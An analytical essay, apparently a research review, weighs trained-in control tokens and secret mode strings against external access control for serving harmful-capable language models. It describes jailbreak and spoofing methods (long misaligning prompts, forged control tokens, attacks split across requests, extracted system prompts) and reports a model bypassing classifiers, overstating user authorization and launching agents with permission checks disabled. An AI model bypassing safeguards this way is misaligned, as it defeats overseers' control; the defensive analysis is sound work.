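Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture assumption alone is weak. The theorem also needs three conditions. The bad component must have some weight, however small (α > 0). Its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ after any prompt. Finally, the components must remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the next sentence must average more than some β > 0, however long the text already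 is.

Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length of

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. In the example, β is log 3, or about 1.10. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives 11.7, so twelve sentences are enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The starting weight enters only through its logarithm, which is why making it much smaller buys so little.

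Wolf and colleagues estimated realistic values of β using Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned copies to behave badly as stand-ins. Their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20. Even at a β of 5, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, far more than the threefold factor in the example. When they fed the chat model text written by a badly behaved copy, its behavior deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted curve predicted.

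Some common defenses only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If a provider samples n answers and returns the best-behaved one, this adds (log n)/β to the formula for that length. In the example, the attacker needs about four more sentences when the provider chooses from 100 answers. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the input raises the required length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length, and in the experiment it delayed the change by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component. If each of the user's sentences triples the odds against the good component and each refusal divides them by three, a user who sends one sentence at a time makes no progress.

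### Do real models behave like this?

Tests with many examples in the prompt give the picture some support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions, each answered as a particular persona, such as a psychopath, would answer it. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. A formula that adds starting odds and evidence on a logarithmic scale predicted these probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. With more examples, the probability rose slowly at first, then steeply as it neared one half.

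However, the evidence grew as the number of examples raised to a power below one, so later examples counted for less. In the worked example, if the evidence grew as the square root of the number of sentences (an exponent chosen only for illustration), reaching even odds would take 71 sentences instead of nine. Wolf and colleagues allow for a β that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A misaligning prompt can still exist then, but the simple formula for its length no longer holds, and an attacker may run into input length limits.

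In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see what safety training changes. The tuned version started with a lower probability of harmful behavior but could still pick it up from examples in the prompt just as well. In small models trained on artificial text, a little fine-tuning shifted the starting probabilities of different patterns but left the models' knowledge of the disfavored ones intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress those patterns.

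### Applying the argument to conditional training

The theorem does not address control tokens specifically, so the following argument is an extrapolation from it. If the harmful mode is P₋ and the safe mode is P₊, conditional training may make α very small when the input has no condition, because the loss falls as the model confines harmful replies to their own label. A smaller α lengthens the attack. But the loss also falls as the modes become more distinct, which should raise β and shorten the attack.

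Ignoring smaller terms, the attack takes log(1/α)/β sentences, so it gets shorter if β grows by a larger factor than log(1/α) does. Suppose conditional training lowers the starting odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, and raises the factor by which each sentence multiplies them from 3 to 30. Then log(1/α) doubles but β roughly triples, so the attack takes six sentences instead of nine. If the factor rises only to 9, β also doubles and the attack still takes nine sentences.

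Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this trade-off in ordinary safety training. They estimated β to be about a fifth as large for a pretrained model as for the safety-trained one. They suggest that safety training might lower the weight of bad behavior while making it easier to single out with a prompt, but leave this as an open conjecture.

Si and colleagues instead interpret separation between modes as evidence of robustness, and their safety alignment margin is meant to measure it. Both readings could be correct. When the modes are well separated, the model gives few harmful replies while the safe mode has nearly all the weight, but its behavior changes more completely once the safe mode loses that weight. A model that behaves well in ordinary use could therefore still fail sharply under attack.

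There is good reason to doubt that training in separate modes must raise β, though. In Si and colleagues' data, every request appears under all three conditions, so a request is equally likely in each mode and its likelihood ratio is 1. A model trained this way could learn to choose its mode from the secret string alone, whatever the user writes. The theorem relies on prompts made of text that the bad component would produce, including harmful replies that a user might paste in or invent. Experiments would have to test whether such text shifts the mode. The margin doesn't measure this, because it compares the modes' responses when each has its own string.

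The limited evidence doesn't favor the pessimistic reading. Korbak and colleagues and Si and colleagues each trained a safe mode that held up fairly well under attack. But Korbak and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had no safety training, and Si and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks. Neither group tried long prompts written in the style of the harmful mode, which the theorem implies is the attack to try.

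### Does training a trait make its opposite easier to reach?

Nardo (2023) made a related but more informal claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Nardo's main reason is that specifying a character in detail takes a lot of information, but reversing its values takes very little. So once training has picked out a helpful, law-abiding assistant, a short prompt can turn it into a rebellious one.

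Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot would tend to turn bad and stay bad, since a villain can pretend to be polite but a polite character has no reason to act like a villain. The mixture formula only partly supports this. One blatantly bad reply can shift the odds far toward the villain. But if the villain is polite only half the time and the good character always is, each polite reply doubles the odds of the good character. The chatbot should then become less likely to turn bad over a long, polite conversation.

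*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a response to Nardo, argues that the effect shouldn't appear when the desired property is simple and the training data already contain both it and its opposite, as is plausibly true of polite and toxic text. This objection limits what Nardo's claim can add to the case against a harmful mode, since the trainers put the harmful behavior there themselves and the Waluigi effect isn't needed to explain it. The claim would matter more if practising the harmful mode also made it easier to reach by ordinary prompting, but Nardo's argument doesn't establish that.

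### Limits of the theorem

An attack prompt may exist but still be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues prove their result by drawing the prompt from the bad component, which an outsider normally can't do. They also show that, under a further assumption about how much the likelihood ratios vary, most long enough samples from that component will work. By their formula and their estimates for one behavior, about five sentences would give a 90% chance of success. So the attacker's main difficulty is getting the right kind of text. A built-in mode could make matters worse, because red-teamers use it to generate harmful text in bulk. If a batch leaked, someone might use it as a source of attack prompts. This is speculative, but a developer could easily test it by pasting such text into the input without the secret string.

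The theorem also applies too broadly to settle the dispute. It covers any model in which a distinct bad component has some remaining weight, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that this includes ordinary models with refusal training. Leaving out the harmful mode is therefore not enough to escape the theorem; the developer would need a model with no such component, which data filtering aims to produce. The useful comparison between a conditional model and an ordinary one is which has the larger ratio of log(1/α) to β. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Si and colleagues measured this ratio for a model with trained-in modes.

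The result also concerns behavior, scored one sentence at a time, and a model can sound like a villain while giving instructions that don't work. The theorem covers defenses that choose among the model's answers, but not an external safeguard that can block all of them.

### One secret for every user

The single-point-of-failure argument doesn't depend on the theorem. In Si and colleagues' design, one fixed string selects the harmful mode for everybody. They intend the string for secure, auditable settings, and on that basis distinguish it from the hidden triggers of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a covert signal. But the string still has to appear in software, and some employees have to be able to use it. If it leaks and the serving stack accepts it from users, the gate fails for every user at once, on every kind of request the mode covers.

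The mixture formula shows how abrupt this failure would be. Si and colleagues' example strings consist of eight lowercase letters and digits, which allows about 2.8 trillion possibilities. Suppose the good component is equally likely to produce any of them, while the bad component always starts with the secret one. Supplying that string then multiplies the odds of the bad component by 2.8 trillion, so starting odds of 1 to 10,000 become 280 million to 1. The large number of possible strings makes the secret one almost impossible to guess, but it also makes the bad component almost certain to take over once someone supplies it.

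An ordinary jailbreak can also spread among users, but it often works on only some requests. A leaked string gives access to behavior that the developer trained the model to produce reliably. Si and colleagues compare protecting the string to protecting a system prompt, and leave the problem of negative-mode misuse to future work.

Companies routinely manage secrets, and they can change a password after a leak or require more than one. A trained-in string is harder to change because the model has learned it. The developer has to fine-tune the model to respond to a new string and ignore the old one. In the meantime, the serving stack can delete the old string from anything users write.

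Giving each customer a separate string would let the provider retire one without disturbing the others, but it would also create more secrets that could leak. If each of 100 strings has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring several barriers lowers the risk. If a string and an account check each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail in only one in 10,000 cases. The risk is higher if the same insider can get past both, so the second barrier should be one that people with access to the string can't switch off.

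## The case for access control: what matters is who can reach the permissive behavior

Supporters of the third view think most of the safety has to come from checks on who is making a request, such as account checks. They argue that any capable model can do harm however its developers trained it, since someone who can find a flaw in a program is well on the way to exploiting it. They add that some people need help with finding and exploiting flaws for legitimate work. If they are right, leaving a harmful mode out of training removes neither the danger nor the need, and providers should put more effort into identity checks, external safeguards and monitoring.

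Suppose 1,000 people ask a model, in the same words, for a working exploit for a known flaw. Of these, 990 have permission to attack the system they are testing and 10 are criminals. A model that has only the request to go on must help all of them or refuse all of them. Better training can't fix this, since even the more selective refusals of Token Inoculation can't separate two people who send the same request. If the provider adds an identity check that passes 90% of the professionals and 10% of the criminals, the model helps 891 professionals and one criminal. Even a mediocre check like this does better than any rule based only on the request.

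Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies this reasoning to cybersecurity. It sorts requests into prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign use. Dual-use work can serve both attackers and defenders. Security professionals routinely develop exploits and break into systems, so Anthropic puts these activities in the high-risk dual-use category and says that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It planned to block such requests to its public model until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

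A model can't verify authorization from a conversation, because anyone can type that they have permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its newest models reports that they accept unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. This is a good reason to check identity outside the model, where the provider can ask for documents and record what it approved.

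### Safety rules in plain language

Access control can work with a setting inside the model if few people can change it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) designed such a setting, called a safety config, in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. It is a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce, and the serving stack puts it at the start of the system prompt. In one example, a game developer allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. In another, a publisher serving Arab and Islamic countries rules out alcoholic drinks, so when asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model has the character serve juice, coffee and tea.

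To train the model, the researchers first sorted risky requests into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can permit any subset of these, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, and ten templates turn them into 2,560 differently worded configs. The researchers paired each request with four configs, chosen so that some permitted everything the request involved and others permitted only part of it or nothing. They collected candidate responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from a copy of it that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing. A language model then judged which risks each response contained, and the response received an error score:

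error = 0.1a + 3b + r

Here a is the number of permitted risk categories in the response, b is the number of forbidden ones, and r is 1 if the response doesn't address the request and 0 otherwise. The researchers built 122,000 pairs in which the preferred response contained no forbidden risk and had a lower error than the other. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

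Suppose the config permits financial crime but forbids privacy violations, and the user asks how to steal someone's identity. A full answer contains both risks and scores 3.1, while a refusal scores 1. Lower is better, so training favors the refusal. If the config permitted both categories, the full answer would score 0.2 and training would favor it. This is conditional training with thousands of conditions, and under some of them the model learns to give harmful answers.

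Zhang and colleagues evaluate the result with their CoSA-Score. Like the combined measure applied to Si and colleagues' models, it multiplies helpfulness by +1 or −1, but here the sign depends on whether the config permits the response. Refusals score zero, and the same detailed answer can gain points under one config and lose them under another.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on configs built around weapons, drugs and sexual content, three categories the researchers left out of training. The ideal filter substitutes a refusal for every response that breaks the config.

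| | CoSA-Score | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, config in the prompt | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| The same with an ideal filter | 0.119 | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Model trained to follow configs | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, filtering its own responses | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |
| The same with an ideal filter | 0.364 | 42.8% | 0.0% |

Training tripled the score, but it also raised the share of helpful responses that broke the rules. An external filter can remove those responses, but it can't increase the helpfulness of a model that tends to refuse. Even with an ideal filter, the original model scored far below the trained one. A provider that wants to serve specialists therefore needs a permissive model behind its filter.

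The filter's quality matters too. The ideal filter leaves no violations because it is the same GPT-4o judge that assigned the scores. When the trained model checked its own responses, it caught half of the violations but also rejected enough permitted answers to lower the overall score. In a smaller test, a human annotator graded answers to 200 prompts from five realistic scenarios. The trained model scored 0.597, slightly above the 0.580 of a less restrictive model whose violations the annotator had removed, though one annotator's grades can't establish such a small difference.

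### Who may change the rules

Zhang and colleagues insist that end users should never have direct access to the controllable model. An authorized person, such as a safety expert at the game company, submits a config. The provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and gives the company an interface with the approved version built in. The company's customers can talk to the model only through that interface.

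The researchers acknowledge in their ethics appendix that people could use configs to get around ethical constraints. They also ask whose values should count when societies disagree about what is safe, and call for an open debate. The review is their main protection against misuse, but they tested only the model, not how often reviewers would approve a dangerous config or how many configs a provider could examine carefully.

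They also recognize that a user might try to change the config through an ordinary message. As evidence of robustness, they cite four general safety benchmarks, on which the trained model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time, the same as before training. But those tests used a one-line system prompt describing a helpful assistant, with no permissive config, so they can't show whether a customer who has permission for violent fiction could use it to get something worse.

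*Beyond Static Alignment* describes a way to limit what even an authorized customer can change. The model first checks each request against a fixed global policy that covers critical risks such as child safety and violent extremism. If it finds one, it redirects or refuses the user without applying the customer's rules. The training data include configs that would permit a critical risk, each paired with a refusal, so the model should still refuse if a reviewer approves such a config by mistake. However, this limit is a learned behavior, and the model that enforces it also receives the customer's text.

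### One set of weights, two levels of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic says they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Under an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic also let some users access models whose output its classifiers didn't restrict.

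| Form | Limits on dangerous requests | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Classifiers block risky cyber and biology work | General public |
| Mythos 5.1 | Some of those classifiers relaxed | Vetted individuals and organizations |
| Claude Security, powered by Mythos 5.1 | The product only scans code and suggests patches | All enterprise customers |
| "Helpful-only" versions from training | No safeguards | Anthropic's own teams and selected testers |

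Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 rerouted certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model.

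The gap between the tiers is large. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in one test. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all of the cyber capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

So Fable and Mythos differ in their external safeguards. Anthropic describes no trained condition that unlocks the permissive behavior and no separately tuned variant for approved customers. The probe reads the model's internal state but doesn't change what the model computes. This setup weakens the argument that a provider needs conditional training to serve experts and the public from the same weights.

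The argument still has some force, because relaxing an external safeguard leaves the model's own refusals in place. Anthropic found that these refusals lowered some scores in its weapons-related biology tests, so it used an earlier helpful-only version for several of those tests. A vetted biologist with Mythos might meet the same refusals, and a trained condition could switch them off. But the helpful-only version also lets Anthropic do its internal red-teaming without putting a harmful mode into the model it sells.

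Similarly, OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Those refusals could come from a classifier, a separately fine-tuned variant or a trained condition, so Astra isn't evidence for any one of these designs.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Events soon after the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 tested both the external safeguards and the identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Tom's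 Hardware reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

Anthropic had never needed to distinguish users by nationality and had no reliable way to verify it in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including U.S. customers. An access program can enforce only the distinctions it has records for. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls.

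It is less clear how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If so, the technique gave users no capability unique to Mythos. This account comes from the company whose product the government had restricted, though Anthropic also says that government testers examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

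Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Because it did not change the model itself, Anthropic could respond within weeks. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Widening that margin increases security professionals' need for exemptions, which makes the process for granting them more important.

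### How access control can fail

Identity checks can pass the wrong people. A criminal can steal an approved customer's password or take a job at the customer's company, and vetting an organization reveals little about each of its employees. Providers can limit the damage by granting narrow exemptions. Anthropic runs separate verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity, so approval for one need not grant access to the other. Claude Security goes further by letting customers benefit from Mythos's capabilities through scans and suggested patches instead of free use of the model.

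Strict checks also exclude people who deserve access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is limited to certain US organizations for now. A hospital in another country may face the same attackers without access to it. In the example of the 1,000 requests, the 99 professionals who fail the check are likely to be the ones without a large employer to vouch for them.

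A safeguard can handle each request correctly and still miss an attack spread across many of them. Testers at Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, they split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable. Offline monitoring, which looks for patterns across many conversations, is the natural defense, but it may find the pattern only after the attacker has finished.

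People can also leave a safeguard out. In tests without the production classifiers, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.5% of harmful requests when it had the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website. Through the developer interface, with no system prompt, the figure was 94.7%, so harmful responses were about 11 times as common. Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safety instructions, so some of the protection depends on customers who may not add them.

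The model itself may undermine access control. Anthropic reports rare cases, during internal use, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Still, an access system has to keep out unauthorized people and also prevent a capable model from bypassing it while working for an authorized user.

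Perhaps the hardest objection is that if the provider can lift the safeguards for an approved customer, then an employee, an intruder or a government with power over the company may be able to lift them for someone else. It would help to require two people to approve each exemption, set an expiry date and keep the records where the person asking can't edit them. Conditional training has the same weakness. Only a model that lacks the dangerous ability avoids it, and that model can't help defenders either. None of these controls stops someone who has stolen the weights.

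The argument for access control is also much stronger for dual-use work than for behavior that hardly anyone legitimately needs. Security professionals write exploits, so a provider has a reason to keep that ability and control who uses it. Few people outside a red team need a model trained to write threats or abuse, so the developer could have left that behavior out with little loss instead of putting it behind an identity check.

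### A setting inside the model or outside it

A provider that offers different levels of access can control them with an external safeguard or with a condition trained into the model. An external safeguard is easier to audit because testers can separate it from the model. They can switch the classifiers off to measure what the model can do, then switch them on to see what gets through. With a trained condition, the ability and the restriction on it are in the same weights, so every test depends on how the model reacts to particular text. Free-form configs make testing harder still because they can be worded in endless ways.

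Plain-language configs do have the advantage that auditors can read them, whereas auditors can't read the exact boundary a classifier draws from its weights. But a config shows only what the model is supposed to do. In Zhang and colleagues' test on unfamiliar categories, 8% of the trained model's responses were helpful in ways the config forbade.

A provider can withdraw an honest customer's access equally quickly under either design, by removing the account's classifier exemption or by no longer supplying the condition that triggers the permissive behavior. The designs differ if the customer has learned that condition. A trained-in condition is hard to retire, so the customer may still be able to use it, whereas knowing how the classifier exemption works doesn't let a customer obtain it by typing a message. An external safeguard is also easier to repair, as Anthropic's new classifier showed.

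An external safeguard can log its verdict on each request alongside the account that sent it. The serving stack can also log the condition it supplied, but this may not show the model's actual mode, because the log still lists the safe condition if a user overrides it. The model in *Beyond Static Alignment* writes down the risk it has identified and the action it has chosen before it answers, which gives investigators more evidence. But this record is model output, so an attack that misleads the model could corrupt it. To find out what the model did, a provider needs to check the response with something outside the model.

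A setting inside the model is safer than external classifiers when the serving stack fails. If a fault drops the condition, a conditional model falls back on its default behavior, which is harmless if the training worked. But a fault that drops the classifiers from Fable gives the public access to Mythos. The provider can prevent this by having the serving stack withhold any response the classifiers haven't checked, but this causes an outage whenever the classifiers fail.

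## Can a user forge or override the setting?

An unauthorized user can try to spoof the setting by supplying the condition that triggers the harmful mode. They can also override the setting by getting the model to misbehave while the safe condition is still in place. An unguessable secret makes spoofing hard but doesn't prevent overrides.

### Settings that users are meant to write

SteerLM users don't need to forge or override the setting, because they choose its values when they run the model. The developers at NVIDIA labelled training responses with seven attributes, including toxicity and violence, each on a scale from 0 to 9. They left out hate speech because they always wanted it off. They deliberately kept toxicity because a video game character may need to be nasty and a red team may need nasty text.

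One test of the setting used 100 conversations, all with the worst rating, from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and raised the toxicity value in steps. Perspective API gave the model's answers an average toxicity score of 0.063 at the lowest setting and 0.104 at the highest, while ChatGPT's answers scored 0.066. Raising the setting did increase toxicity, but only modestly, and a toxicity score is a poor measure of whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

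NVIDIA advertises that its released model SteerLM Llama-2 13B can be steered by "quality, helpfulness, and toxicity". In the sample program in the model's public description, the caller writes all the values into the prompt. NVIDIA also warns in the description that it did not remove toxicity from the underlying Llama 2 model.

SteerLM's developers recognized that malicious users might exploit the toxicity and violence settings. They suggested limiting which attributes users can control, unless a user shows an acceptable reason for more access. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) kept toxicity among the nine labels for a later 70-billion-parameter model and set it to 0 by default. *Llama2 13B SteerLM RM*, which describes the model that scored the training responses, defines the attribute as covering vulgar, harmful or potentially biased content. NVIDIA advertises the 70-billion-parameter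 model as giving users control over creativity, complexity and verbosity, and doesn't mention toxicity. Leaving toxicity out of the advertising doesn't control access to it, because the model still learned the label, and anyone who knows the label and can write in the right place can try it.

NVIDIA's *Access Nemotron 3 8B on Hugging Face* gives a prompt format that sets the values for hate speech and sexual content to 0.

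A provider that reserves some attributes for itself needs a way to tell its own values from a user's. The sample program for the 13-billion-parameter model pastes the question into the same string as the values. This is harmless when one person writes both. But a game company that fixed toxicity at 0 and let players write the questions would have to check those questions for anything that looked like a setting.

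### Where a condition can sit

| Place | What separates a genuine condition from a forged one | What breaks the separation |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Nothing inside the model | Anyone can type there |
| System prompt | Its position before the user's text, and sometimes a secret string | A leak, a customer who can edit the system prompt, or a model that gives the user's text equal weight |
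| Start of the assistant's turn | The serving stack opens this turn after the user's message has ended | An interface that lets callers write the first words of the reply |
| Reserved vocabulary item | A token number that ordinary typing should never produce | Software that turns typed characters into the reserved token |
| Channel outside the text | A separate input that only the serving stack can set | An interface or a bug that exposes this input |

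The first three places are all parts of one token sequence. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, but the model's architecture doesn't enforce different levels of trust for different parts. The model has to learn from training which parts to trust more.

If the control token is a reserved item in the model's vocabulary, software can prevent users from forging it by typing its text. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, can process the user's message separately with reserved items switched off. A typed copy of the control token then becomes several ordinary tokens. But some software joins all the text into one string before converting it. A typed copy can then become the real control token, and the model receives no record of who wrote it.

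A channel outside the text would avoid this problem. Peng and colleagues' learned vectors come close. They correspond to no vocabulary item, so users cannot type them, although some text might have a similar effect. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a model that reads a written instruction about a concept with one that its developers steer using signals computed from examples or a description of the concept. The study concerns control, not security. A computed signal would be hard to forge only if callers could neither set it directly nor choose the examples that produce it.

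### What happens when a user types the token

*Mark, Don't Erase* contains the most direct test of spoofing. The inoculated model refuses hazardous biology questions by default and answers them when the serving stack writes a reserved token at the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers compared the model's behavior with and without this token to its behavior under two kinds of forgery. In the first, a user adds the token to the end of a question and the tokenizer encodes it as the real reserved token. In the second, the tokenizer has no entry for the token, so it splits the typed characters into five ordinary tokens. The table gives percentages for two of the three models they tested. The general questions are the non-science part of MMLU.

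| | Qwen2.5-14B: hazardous correct | Qwen: virology refused | Qwen: general refused | Llama 3.1-8B: hazardous correct | Llama: virology refused | Llama: general refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider supplies the token | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| No token | 10.1 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 0.5 |
| User types it, read as the real token | 8.2 | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
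| User types it, split into pieces | 2.3 | 77.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 21.8 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the 10.1% without a token is lower than the 17.9% in the researchers' main comparison with unlearning and refusal training, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. For the main comparison, the researchers used plain exam text with no markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and averaged three runs. For the serving tests, they trained the models in the chat format, because only a test in that format can show whether it matters which turn contains the token.

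The token's position matters a great deal. The forged token in the third row is the same vocabulary item as the genuine one, but it gains the user nothing. In training, the answer always came directly after the token. When the user types the token, the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn come between it and the answer. The model apparently learned to respond to the token only when it comes directly before the answer.

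On Llama, though, forging the token makes the model refuse 99.2% of general questions, which have nothing to do with biology. A user who typed the token would disrupt only their own conversation, but an assistant also reads text that other people wrote, such as web pages and emails. Someone could hide the token in a document to stop the assistant from answering questions about it. The researchers did not test this with documents, so it is unknown how far the effect would carry into a long input.

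Removing the token from the public tokenizer doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the typed string was split into ordinary tokens, Llama still refused all of the biology and virology questions and 21.8% of the general ones, and Qwen's refusals on virology tripled. The serving stack would have to delete the string from the input.

It isn't clear why Llama reacts so strongly. The researchers set the token's starting vector in Llama to the average of the vectors for eight words such as "virus", "toxin" and "pandemic", whereas in Qwen they used the average for existing special tokens. A token that already resembled "pandemic" might make any question look dangerous. But they used the same eight words for Microsoft's Phi-4, which refused no general questions when a user typed the token. A provider would therefore have to test each model separately.

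Some services let developers write the opening words of the assistant's reply, for example to make the model answer in a fixed format. If such a service accepted the reserved token there, the caller's input would be identical to the provider's, and the model should answer about 80% of the hazardous questions correctly, as in the top row. The researchers rely on this position for security because, they say, text from a user message can't appear there. They recommend keeping the token out of everything callers can send.

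### Random strings and missing strings

Si and colleagues tested the bilingual version of their three-mode model with the secret string in the system prompt either wrong or absent. The scores below are on their 0–100 scale, where a refusal counts as 50.

| | English average | English jailbreaks only | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive string | 97.45 | 94.30 | 95.13 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 87.40 | 91.51 |
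| Random string | 90.83 | 83.35 | 88.27 |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 78.29 | 69.05 | 73.66 |

So a lost or corrupted string doesn't broadly expose the negative mode. Si and colleagues say the model falls back on safe behavior inherited from Qwen3-8B. That can't be the whole explanation, because even without a valid string the model scores 12 to 16 points above Qwen3-8B on the English average. Some of what it learned under the positive string must carry over to inputs without it.

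The scores don't show how many responses were harmful. On English jailbreaks, the model scored 16.65 points below a perfect score with the random string. That shortfall could mean anything from 16.65% harmful responses and no refusals to 33.3% refusals and no harmful responses. The actual mix is presumably somewhere in between, and a provider would need the separate percentages to decide whether the fallback is safe.

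Oddly, a random string also does worse than no string. An ordinary password check rejects all wrong guesses in the same way, so an attacker learns nothing from a failed one. But if some wrong strings push a neural network slightly towards the negative mode, as they may, an attacker could keep the ones that work best and alter them step by step, without ever finding the secret. The result could equally mean that an unfamiliar string makes the model more cautious. Si and colleagues report only the average for random strings, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

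Blind guessing is impractical by comparison, since trying all 2.8 trillion possible strings at 1,000 guesses a second would take 89 years. But the bilingual model also uses short, readable labels that anyone could guess to choose between American and Chinese content policies. A user who typed the other country's label might get answers under a policy that the provider did not intend for them, although nobody has reported testing this.

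### How secret is a system prompt?

Si and colleagues compare protecting the string to protecting a system prompt. That is not very reassuring, since users have often gotten chatbots to repeat instructions that their providers meant to hide. The model has to read the system prompt to follow it, so the text is always available to copy into a reply.

The public service uses the positive string, so a user who extracts the system prompt gets only the string already applied to them. The negative string appears only on the red team's system. The model also wasn't trained to write any of the strings, because the training loss counts only the responses. An outsider would be more likely to get the negative string from source code, a configuration file, a log or an employee than from the model.

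Someone who obtains the negative string would still have to deliver it through a user message, while the system prompt contains the positive string. The model would then see two strings that never appeared together in training. It might follow the one in the system prompt because of its position, as the inoculated Qwen model seems to, or it might follow whichever came last. Si and colleagues claim that prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model reads, can't trigger the negative mode because users never see the string. That argument relies only on secrecy. A provider could test whether position also helps by putting the genuine string in a user message and measuring the share of harmful responses.

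### What a determined attacker might try

The forgeries in both studies were simple and fixed in advance. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, the user adds one token at the end of a question. Real attackers look at the response and try again. The researchers assume an adversary who can see the model's scores for each possible next token, which would make this trial and error much easier, but their serving tests don't use those scores.

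The most important missing test is of interfaces that let callers write the start of the assistant's turn. Testers should try the genuine token there to see whether the serving stack removes it, and the split-up version, which might work better there than in the user's message. They should then repeat the forgeries with the token inside uploaded files and in long conversations. They should also check whether users can imitate the markers between turns, because a convincing imitation would make user text look as if it came from the provider.

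The risk from customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model through the provider's service needs a separate test. These customers never see the weights, but they can submit training examples, and some of those might weaken the connection between the condition and the harmful answers. Neither group tested for this.

Test results also depend on how many attempts are made. Trying each request once doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with thousands of attempts, so a report should give the number of attempts, the number of distinct harmful requests that eventually succeeded, and the worst result for any one string.

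### Getting harmful answers without the condition

A user can jailbreak the model without forging a token. They might disguise a request as fiction, spread it over several messages or persuade the model that its rules don't apply. The model then gives a harmful answer even though the serving stack still supplies the safe condition. The mixture argument predicts this for any model in which some bad component keeps a little weight.

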